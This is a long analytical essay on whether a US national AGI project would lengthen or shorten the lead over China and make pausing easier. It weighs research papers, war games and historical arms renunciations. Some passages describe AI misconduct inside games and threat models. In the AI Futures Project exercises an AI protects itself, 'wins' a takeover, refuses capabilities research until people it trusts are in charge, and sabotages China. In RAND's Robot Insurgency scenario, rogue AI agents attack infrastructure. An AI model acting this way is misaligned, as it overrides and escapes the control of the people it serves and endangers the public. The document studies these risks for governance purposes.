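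A single national project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling computing power would speed up American development and lengthen the lead, which would allow the project to slow down later. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer independent teams might produce fewer new ideas. China might centralize its own labs, perhaps more efficiently than the United States. It might also try harder to steal the model weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips.

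Suppose, for illustration, that the United States needs 24 months to build AGI and its rival needs 30, a lead of 6 months. Pooling computing power saves 4 months and bureaucracy adds 3, so a merged American project needs 23. If the rival doesn't react, the lead grows to 7 months. If the rival centralizes too and needs only 26 months, the lead shrinks to 3.

| Illustrative case | US ready | Rival ready | Lead | US deploys if it never pauses | Latest the US can deploy without falling behind |
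|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months | Month 24 | Month 30 |
| Merger, no reaction | Month 23 | Month 30 | 7 months | Month 23 | Month 30 |
| Merger, rival centralizes | Month 23 | Month 26 | 3 months | Month 23 | Month 26 |

The merger brings deployment forward by a month, whatever the rival does, unless someone decides to pause. A longer lead only lets the project deploy later without falling behind, and how much later depends on the rival's speed. If the rival doesn't react, the merged project gets one extra month to test a finished system, but it still has to deploy by month 30 to stay level. If the rival centralizes, that deadline comes four months earlier.

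Equally cautious leaders could therefore deploy sooner with a merger than without one. If they always spent half their lead on safety, they would deploy after 27 months without a merger, 26.5 months with one, and 24.5 months if the rival centralized.

The best argument for merging, which these numbers leave out, is that the second-best American lab may be close behind the leader. If that lab would be ready in month 25, the leading company is only one month ahead of it, even though the country is six months ahead of the rival. A company determined to be first could hardly pause. A merger would give the people in charge three months for a pause in the bad case and seven in the good one. But a regulator with the power to make both American labs wait could have six months without a merger, and the rival would have no national project to respond to.

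The result also depends on the guess about bureaucracy. If bureaucracy added 12 months rather than 3, the merged project would take 32 months, and the rival would finish first. Theft of the model weights could also eliminate the lead. Forethought expects a single project's weights to be harder to steal but more tempting to China, and doesn't know which effect would be larger.

The project's leaders might find it hard to pause even with a long lead. A president who had merged an entire industry to beat China would have to explain why the project was stopping while it was ahead. Hadshar and Davidson think this could make a pause less likely, even if the merger had lengthened the lead.

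Forethought tentatively concludes that centralization would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A monopoly would also have less reason to sell its best models, so the public might get them later or never. Forethought's conclusion depends partly on its estimate that the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment is below 10 percent, which it acknowledges is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who thought the danger was much greater might accept more concentrated power to gain a few months for testing, but would also need to believe that the project would use the time that way.

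### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions that make racing look necessary, and try to show that the same assumptions imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

They assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. That would require the superintelligence to improve very suddenly, since otherwise other states could keep up, and to stop a nuclear power from threatening retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If he is right, the trap is less dangerous, but there is also less reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that losing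 would be much less frightening if the winner gained no decisive advantage.

Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments are rational, care most about survival and understand what superintelligence could do, which may not be true of real governments. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have never dealt with superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a war over it. But a rival that dismisses superintelligence is also unlikely to be racing toward it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list a racing rival as one of the assumptions on which the case for racing depends.

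If both assumptions hold, an American project could provoke a war. China might attack datacenters or chip factories before the project finished, hoping that a limited strike would not escalate. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack. It might not understand the stakes, but then there would be no one to race. The United States might hide the project, but projects of this size are hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that neither side could risk pausing for safety.

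The best reply comes from Rendall and colleagues, who point out that both countries have nuclear weapons and that it is hard to imagine either starting a war to stop apparently harmless computer research. They also doubt that cyberattacks alone would stop a program. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AIs were visibly improving themselves very quickly. This timing is awkward for Aschenbrenner's plan, because the project would want to pause then, and a pause would prolong the period in which China had most reason to strike.

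A race also makes it easier to lose control of the AI. If a superintelligence could defeat the world's armies, losing control of it would be disastrous. The sudden progress required for such an advantage would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling the AI. A supporter of the Project could answer that progress would be just as sudden in a private lab, and that only a secure lead would give anyone a chance to slow down. This is a good argument against leaving the labs to compete, but a weaker one against the agreement Katzke and Futerman want, under which neither country builds the system.

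Katzke and Futerman's last concern is that a national project would make a coup much easier, because the few people in charge of an AI that could defeat foreign armies would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. Aschenbrenner argues that the American armed forces could already seize power, and that laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have prevented it. He would rather rely on them than on the chief executive of a startup. But officers' refusals matter less once machines can do their jobs. Katzke and Futerman think the AI itself would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, and that a rushed, secret project would leave little time to work out how to make it do so.

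### Whether the race is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country's payoff is 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did.

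Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these numbers, a state needs very little trust in its rival, so imperfect inspections could be enough. But the numbers are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on how good it would be to win. If racing while the rival holds back were worth 9 rather than 2, *p* would have to be greater than 50 percent.

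Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational state would still race to build superintelligence. The United States believes that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes that if it doesn't, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. Inspections that cut the chance of China building it below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

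A more elaborate model suggests that the trust dilemma is one possibility among several. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between pausing and racing, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It then varies the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the severity of a catastrophe and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

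If both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, each pauses regardless of what the other does. If they consider it somewhat less bad, they may face a trust dilemma. When the states are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race. When one state is ahead, it may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the other keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

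Aschenbrenner needs the uneven case, in which the leader slows down while the rival presses on. A merger that widened the gap might help bring that about. But a merger that led China to centralize and cut the lead from six months to three could push both countries toward the outcome in which neither dares to pause. Roussel and colleagues measure the gap in overall capability rather than in months, so their model supports the direction of this effect but not its size.

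### Rules that could make a project stop

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes seven features that could make such a project safer, but takes no position on whether a government should merge the labs. The features include protected channels for reporting dangers and dissent, rules for pausing, internal auditors, and a board with legal authority. The board would also limit how far AIs could automate research. One division would track rivals and prepare for diplomacy, and another team would develop ways to verify international agreements.

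Under the pause rules, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by asking one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person asking for the halt might have to justify it within an hour. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. The President could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the system to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line.

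The project would also have checkpoints before and after a model's main training, before its internal deployment, and whenever it was about to get new permissions. At each one, the staff would present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptably low. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed, so a divided board would stop the project by default. Under a two-thirds rule, the 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* would not have been enough to keep using Agent-4.

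Hastings-Woodhouse sees one clear advantage in a government monopoly. The monopoly could adopt a single set of thresholds for pausing without the risk that a less careful American competitor would overtake it. In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

These rules could cause long delays if applied strictly. Hastings-Woodhouse does not think anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. But Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that fear of an adversary might lead the project to accept inconclusive tests. Congress would have to give the board its authority and could later take it away. Forethought raises a similar doubt about a single project, asking what would stop a very powerful organization from ignoring any limits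 on its power.

### MIRI's view of a national project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, opposes a national project but has studied how one might work. Its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a national project with three alternatives. The first is a worldwide halt, which governments would prepare for by building an "off switch", the ability to monitor and stop dangerous AI work. The second is light regulation of private companies. The third is for countries to slow each other's progress by threatening sabotage.

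| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as lasting dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgments of two researchers who believe that building superintelligence soon would, by default, lead to loss of control. They think moving from private companies to a national project would keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but would leave the risk of losing control just as high and increase the risks of war and dictatorship.

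Barnett and Scher list seven ways the project could fail. The American lead could prove too small, dangerous capabilities could spread, or a war could break out. Progress could hit hardware or software limits. The AI could be misaligned, or it could work as intended without giving the United States a decisive advantage. The government could also fail, for example through a power grab. Some of the remedies conflict. Moving fast protects the lead, but Barnett and Scher argue that people need time to notice and solve safety problems, so a racing project would solve only the easiest ones.

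Still, Barnett and Scher see how a merger could make a later halt easier. The government would have fewer developers to stop, and the export controls and security measures that protected its lead would also help to enforce a halt. The project's engineers could even switch to building the technology needed for one. But Barnett and Scher don't assume that a halt would follow. They ask how the project would recognize that its strategy was too dangerous, and observe that the people in charge might have to give up power to change course.

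### Slower and more private designs

A government could also test its competence before merging all AGI projects. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would start with a pilot project. Investment would grow depending on the results, and the partnership would absorb the remaining projects later. This addresses Aschenbrenner's doubt about the government better than his own plan does. But Belfield expects that building the necessary institutions will take years or decades, while Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence by 2030.

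In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development in private hands and letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that build it. The host government would promise not to nationalize those companies, but it could still block unsafe products and shut down work on more advanced models until they met safety standards. The state would therefore have much of the stopping power that the Project is supposed to provide, without owning or running the companies.

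Bostrom hopes that foreign shareholders would have less reason to race against the companies or sabotage them. A purely American project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population from ownership, whereas China could own part of a company open to foreign investors, perhaps with each country capped at 20 percent. He concedes that this would not persuade China to abandon its own effort today. It might make that effort less urgent, and slowing a rival helps the American lead as much as speeding up the American project.

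Open investment is compatible with one company or several. Bostrom takes no position on the number, but notes that a leading developer has less room to pause when others are close behind. If that is the main concern, the government could license only one company or force a merger, while leaving ownership open. A country could then end the race among its own companies without founding a state project to win the international race.

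Bostrom also shares Aschenbrenner's worry that ordinary regulation would be too slow during a burst of progress. He suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials working inside the company, or an oversight board. The board would be much like the committee in *AI 2027* and depend just as heavily on its members' judgment.

Bostrom wants influential people to own shares because they would then resist confiscation, but they might also resist a long halt, since it would lose them money. His partial answer is that shareholders have to live in the world their company creates, so they may care about more than dividends. That gives them a reason to support a halt only if they believe the danger is real.

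## Strategy games about AI races

In a strategy game, the players decide what a president would do with a lead over China, a question that Aschenbrenner and the AI 2027 team had to answer themselves. Each player represents a government, a company or some other party and has to respond to what the other players do, so a game can produce moves that a lone author would miss. Researchers can also run the same game many times and see how often players slow down.

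### How Intelligence Rising works

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge devised Intelligence Rising in 2017 as a free-form role-play and turned it into a structured game two years later. They use it mainly to teach people about the risks of advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play.

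Two teams play states, typically the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Most games have 8 to 12 players, so each team usually has two or three. A full game takes four to five hours and a shortened one about three, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

Each turn, a team divides its AI research effort between two lines of technology, one based on language and world-modelling and the other on learning by trial and error in complex environments. It also takes up to two "policy actions", which can be almost anything the players can describe, such as proposing a treaty, stealing a rival's research or nationalizing a company. The limit forces teams to prioritize, so a government that uses both actions on espionage can't pass a safety law that turn.

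Teams commit to their moves before they learn what the others have chosen, and they can keep some moves secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once. Whether an action works depends partly on the team's budget and its scores for military, diplomatic and cyber power, but much depends on the facilitator's judgment. New AI products also create "concerns", harms that players can use their actions to reduce. Each team has its own way to win, and all the teams can lose together.

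Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the last level of the technology radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In the game, it is either an AGI that pursues goals of its own or a collection of AI services with comparable effects. A team that reaches this level can deploy the system or hold it back to make it safer.

### What teams did with the most powerful AI

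In the 43 games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues never saw a team delay deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although almost every game presented the choice. This was true of both company and state teams, so it undercuts the idea that a government would be more careful when deciding whether to deploy, but it doesn't suggest that a government would be less careful.

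If the choice came up in 40 independent games and no team delayed, the true rate of delay is probably below 7 percent, because at that rate 40 games in a row without a delay would happen only about 5 percent of the time. However, facilitators filled out record forms for only 17 games and relied largely on memory for the rest. Counting only the 17 games with forms would raise the limit to about 16 percent. Both limits apply only to similar players under the same rules.

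Many of the players already worried about AI. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. The lack of delays is more striking among players one might expect to be unusually cautious, but they were playing roles. A safety researcher who plays the Chinese government may deploy a dangerous system because the researcher thinks Beijing would, and the outcome then reflects the researcher's opinion of Beijing.

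Teams may also deploy simply because they know the game will end that afternoon, and if they hold their system back, they may never find out what it would have done. The players knew the danger and had a real alternative within the rules, so their choice resembles a decision to accept risk. However, they had nothing to lose by being wrong.

The finding also applies only to the end of the game. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold, so the teams did sometimes try to restrain the race earlier. The finding concerns a system far more powerful than the two models that the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw in June 2026, so that order neither confirms nor contradicts it.

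### Who had the final say

When the US government formed a partnership with an AI company in the game, the company often kept the final say. The government could supply money and protection, which would tend to speed up development, without gaining the power to stop a deployment. These partnerships can't show what officials would do with that power, so not all 43 games test state control.

Changes of administration also upset earlier governments' agreements. A slowdown that depends on one president's promise could end with the next election, even if the danger hasn't changed. Turnover could also break up a partnership that was speeding up development, so it makes state control less predictable without clearly making development faster or slower.

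In most games, companies made progress faster than governments could plan for it, and the policies governments adopted mostly reacted to harms that had already appeared. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, because they thought regulators had been slow with cars and social media. The players' failure to act early is still informative about bureaucratic delay, but the consequences of that failure are not, because they come from the rules.

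### RAND's crisis exercises

In the "Day After" exercises run by the research organization RAND, players lead a government that is already in trouble. Ten to sixteen people usually play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The exercise has two turns and lasts two hours. Girven reported in October 2025 that RAND had run 52 of them, using nine scenarios, and described the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds.

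The scenario closest to a race is Two Moonshots, which had been run six times when *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) described it. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says its own system has reached AGI and asks the US government for help.

The players often proposed more investment and looser energy rules, and sometimes proposed giving the labs access to classified data. Beyond that, they disagreed. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or slow China's. Players who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response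 that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures.

All these players held the same kind of office and read the same briefing, so their disagreement came from their beliefs about AGI and China, not from the form of state control. A president's choice of advisers might therefore affect the pace more than whether the government owns the labs. However, the scenario pushes players toward speed by opening with a rival's crash program and a deadline, and Predd and colleagues did not compare it with a version in which China was hesitating.

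In another *Infinite Potential* report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of Robot Insurgency, a game in which the danger is the AI itself. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading around the world.

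Players in all four runs wanted to shut down potentially infected systems, though they doubted that the government could do it. Their wider response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war that might require American forces to mobilize around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They considered these responses incompatible, so wrongly blaming China in the first few days could give them a reason for war instead of a reason to slow down. Uncertainty about further attacks also made players more willing to take disruptive preventive measures.

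RAND's players faced a different situation from those in Intelligence Rising, so their willingness to shut down infected robots doesn't necessarily contradict what happened there. They were responding to deaths, and shutting down a robot meant giving up much less than abandoning a finished AGI. Neither result shows whether officials would hold back a system that hadn't yet harmed anyone.

RAND has better access to officials than most game designers. By Smith and colleagues' participant counts, 17 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were current or former US officials, including all 11 in the last run. The others were analysts, many of them junior. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later RAND series of ten exercises, with 119 participants, about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. As in Robot Insurgency, the players face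 a disaster that has already begun.

### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project's exercises come closer to the decision in *AI 2027*, where officials have to judge a suspect system before it does obvious harm. Steven Adler played the AI in one of them, which he describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people took part, including players for the president and the president's chief of staff and a single player representing the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. Dice determined the AI's values, and Adler's AI had to protect itself whenever its survival conflicted with the good of humanity.

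AI abilities in the exercise improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, so the exercise can't test that forecast. The team also drew on its earlier exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*, so the exercise and the scenario are not fully independent. If Washington races in both, that may reflect the same assumption.

Players have informally described other runs with different starting assumptions. In one, the American president was much more competent, and much more afraid of AI, than the players expected a real one to be. The United States led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In another, the Chinese government was unusually competent and afraid of AI, while Washington and the labs behaved as the players expected. There was no pause, and the AIs won easily. China had little to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't fear an AI takeover, and the game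 began only about nine months before superintelligence.

The scenario specified caution in both runs, so neither shows how likely a government is to be cautious. Together they suggest that caution is worth more in the leading country than in the one behind, but two games with different players are weak evidence.

In a third run, the Trump administration had taken over the American company, and the AI refused to do more capabilities research until people it trusted were in charge. It was still willing to sabotage China's progress. State control slowed development in this run only because the person playing the AI decided that it would object, a possibility that neither side of the debate usually considers.

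| Exercise | Situation | What players did about pace |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, 43 games | A team can deploy radically transformative AI | No team delayed over imminent safety concerns |
| Two Moonshots, 6 runs | China starts a 12-month push for AGI | Disagreed over whether to speed up or seek an accord |
| Robot Insurgency, 4 runs | AI agents have already attacked infrastructure | Sought shutdowns of infected systems in every run |
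| AI Futures Project, 1 run | The US president is competent and fears AI | Agreed to an international pause |
| AI Futures Project, 1 run | China's government is competent and fears AI | Did not pause |

The last column is not a reliable measure of how often governments slow down, because the players faced different decisions and the scenario writers had already decided much of what would count as a good reason.

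### Designing a better test

None of these exercises has a control group. To find out whether state control changes the pace of deployment, researchers would need to run the same scenario under different forms of control and randomly assign groups of players to them. The final decision to deploy would belong to the company in some games and to a government in others, with the same evidence about the system and the same lead over the nearest rival. Another set of games could change that lead from two months to two years.

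*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members in a crisis where criminals had exploited a government-backed frontier model. Running the same crisis with a purely private model would show whether officials are slower to restrict a system in which their own government has a stake.

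The facilitators' influence is a harder problem. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising helped design the game, decided how players' actions turned out, and helped write the paper. They also exchanged lessons between games, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that all this could push the story in particular directions. Facilitators differed somewhat in how they handled nationalization and the safety of advanced systems, the two rulings that matter most for whether state control slows or speeds deployment. A better game would fix the rules for both in advance and have them applied by someone who doesn't know which version is being tested.

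Researchers could use dice like Adler's to tell caution from mere delay. If a roll decides whether the AI is misaligned, and players see only imperfect test results, researchers can check whether a government holds back dangerous systems longer than safe ones. They would also have to record internal, military and public deployment separately.

Such an experiment would need many games. Suppose players delayed in 20 percent of games under company control and 50 percent of games under state control. Researchers would need about 40 games of each kind, by a standard statistical calculation, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even this large difference. Intelligence Rising took almost four years to reach 43 games. RAND's two-hour format could reach 80 much sooner, but two hours may be too short for players to build a lead and then face the choice of whether to give it up by delaying.

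Organizers could supply some of the missing stakes by paying the winning team a bonus and cancelling everyone's payment after a catastrophe, though losing a fee is far less serious than losing a war or a country. They could also keep the number of turns secret so that nobody deploys just to see the ending. Running the same game with serving officials and with students would help too. If both groups made similar choices, the cheaper student games would be a better guide to what officials do in such exercises, though perhaps not to what they would do in office.

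## Governments that stopped their own weapons programs

Governments have sometimes given up real weapons, which players in a strategy game never do. On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program without a treaty or any promise from the Soviet Union. Many of his advisers' papers are now public, so researchers can see which arguments he received.

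### The review of 1969

The United States had worked on germ weapons since World War II. By the late 1960s, chemical and biological warfare had become publicly controversial. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army nerve gas testing ground in Utah. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, traces the government's review of these weapons to Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who expected the criticism to grow and asked for a study in April 1969. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one in May. The State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the arms control agency and the president's science office took part. The Pentagon was late with its share, and Kissinger moved the deadline to October 5, according to the State Department's guide to the papers,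 *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

That summer, the President's Science Advisory Committee had recommended that the country renounce germ weapons and destroy its stocks. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, sent Kissinger studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of little use.

The agencies' final report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), describes a small program. It cost $36.4 million a year, roughly 0.05 percent of defense spending. The armed forces had eight aircraft sprayers for germs, no missiles to deliver them, and no large stock of powdered agent.

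Nixon's advisers gave him four options:

1. Keep both lethal germs and incapacitating ones, which make people ill for several days.
2. Keep only the incapacitating ones.
3. Keep no weapons, but continue research for both attack and defense.
4. Continue research for defense only.

Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to limit the program to defensive research. The National Security Council staff found in their summary of the review that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". After a germ attack, the government would have to notice the outbreak, work out who had caused it, strike back with germs and wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, thought the first infections might take two weeks to appear and the retaliation another two. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would already have done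 the killing. The staff also doubted that anyone could predict the effects of germs or confine them to a target.

### The military's objection

*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of the November 18 meeting at which Nixon heard both sides. Nixon began by calling it a "difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge." General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, presented the program as cheap insurance. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years. Nobody could verify what the Soviet Union had, and Wheeler thought it would be a catastrophe if the United States could not respond to an attack.

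After DuBridge questioned the value of retaliating with germs, Wheeler conceded that the chiefs felt less strongly about germs than about chemical weapons and would like a minimal defensive research program. Laird, Wheeler's civilian superior, said later that germ weapons did not deter anyone. The military's opposition was fairly mild, and the meeting took less than two hours.

Nixon said publicly that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. In private, he also told the meeting that the public relations aspect was very important, and he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved the same thing.

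Fear of proliferation may have been another reason. In *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Jonathan Tucker, a historian of the decision, finds it plausible that American planners worried about poorer hostile countries acquiring germs as a cheap answer to nuclear weapons. Secret American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale. On this account, Nixon's renunciation was partly meant to mislead other countries into thinking germs weren't worth the effort. The declassified papers lend this some support, since the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group warned that even a country with a limited industrial base could acquire a crude capability. The judgment that germs had little military value thus applied to a country that already had thousands of nuclear warheads.

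### Why Nixon kept chemical weapons

The same review also covered chemical weapons, which Nixon kept. The United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, and the proposed 1970 budget for chemical warfare was $172 million, nearly five times the cost of the germ program. Some officials argued that nuclear weapons would deter a gas attack just as well as a germ attack. They lost that argument, although the president, the advisers and the available substitute were the same as in the decision on germ weapons.

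One difference between chemical and biological weapons was that gas works within minutes, so soldiers can use it in battle. Another was the size of the Soviet chemical arsenal. American intelligence estimated the stockpile at 275,000 tons, though it had some evidence that this was too high. It also believed that about a third of the warheads for Soviet tactical missiles were chemical. Supporters of the American chemical program argued that a president facing a gas attack in Europe might find a conventional response too weak and a nuclear one too dangerous. Laird and Wheeler agreed about chemical weapons, despite their disagreement over biological ones.

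By contrast, American officials knew very little about the Soviet germ program. Wheeler used this ignorance to argue for keeping the weapons, but it also meant that nobody could point to a particular Soviet threat that American germ weapons would counter.

Nixon knew the danger of germ weapons and had a workable alternative when he gave them up, so his decision is evidence of how much risk he would accept. However, he lost very little by it. A president who declines a large risk for a tiny gain may still accept the same risk for a weapon that the generals badly want, and Nixon's decision on chemical weapons suggests that he was not generally inclined to give such weapons up.

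### What the Army destroyed and the CIA kept

Nixon's order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), confined the biological weapons program to defensive research but allowed any offensive research necessary to determine what defenses the country needed. It did not settle the status of toxins, poisons that come from living organisms but cannot reproduce or spread from person to person. The Army had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a toxin that causes food poisoning. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of stockpiling toxins, whether the Army grew them or synthesized them chemically. Nixon closed this gap in February 1970 by renouncing toxins made by either method.

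The Army destroyed its biological stocks, including 220 pounds of anthrax, between 1971 and 1973. Laird planned to halve the biological research budget to about $10 million a year and give the laboratories at Fort Detrick and the plant at Pine Bluff to the health department. After the transfer, a later president could not restart production in a month.

The CIA disobeyed Nixon's order by secretly keeping a small collection of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. According to Wampler, the collection could have sickened or killed millions of people. It came to light in 1975 in the hearings of the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, where the former CIA director Richard Helms testified that he had known about the order. A president who ordered a halt to AGI development would face a similar problem with model weights, which are far easier to copy and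 hide than anthrax.

### The Soviet program after 1972

The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons but provides for no inspections. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government then greatly expanded its program. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that worked on germ weapons under the cover of civilian work on vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head who moved to the United States in 1992, said it had employed more than 30,000 people. Its scientists developed smallpox and plague as weapons and bred bacteria that resisted antibiotics.

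In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Carter administration asked for an explanation in 1980, and by 1986 the US government was publishing its suspicions in the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986). But Western governments learned how large the program was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. By then the violation had gone on for about fifteen years. Boris Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992.

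Nixon's advisers in the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group warned that the proposed convention had no on-site verification and that the United States could not detect violations on its own. They also listed an argument for signing anyway, which was that the convention would leave the country no less secure if it was going to limit itself to research. Nixon's decision to stop the program did not depend on Soviet honesty, because he had concluded that he did not need the weapons even if the Soviet Union had them. That reasoning held up reasonably well. Soviet cheating created new dangers, including stocks of smallpox virus grown for war, but it did not give the Soviet Union a way to win a war with a nuclear power.

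Without inspections, the United States also could not prove that it had stopped. Wampler thinks several things led Soviet officials to suspect that it hadn't, including the offensive studies allowed under defensive research. The CIA's anthrax probably added to the suspicion once the hearings had exposed it. It is hard to say how much this suspicion mattered, since the Soviet Union had been working on germ weapons since the 1920s and might have continued anyway.

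### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, after years of public concern about fallout. Each had promised to stop, without a treaty, while negotiators in Geneva discussed a permanent ban. Those talks stalled over inspections, particularly after American scientists concluded that small underground explosions were harder to detect than they had thought.

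President Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on September 1. It carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Such a series takes a long time to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have started during the moratorium.

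The United States carried out an underground test two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, but took until April 1962 to begin a series of atmospheric tests. By secretly planning its return to testing, the Soviet Union gained a head start of almost eight months in the atmosphere. The United States could tolerate the delay because it already had a much larger arsenal, and both countries and Britain agreed on the 1963 test ban.

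The moratorium also shows that halting one activity may do little to slow deployment. The American stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to about 22,000 in 1961 because factories kept producing weapons from designs that engineers had already tested. Deployment could likewise grow under a ban on training new AI models if the ban allowed governments to keep using the models they had.

### South Africa's bombs

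South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and had started on a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ordered them dismantled in early 1990. Engineers finished the work in 1991, and the country then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. De Klerk told the public about the bombs only in 1993. International inspectors examined the sites and production records and found no sign that the government had kept a weapon.

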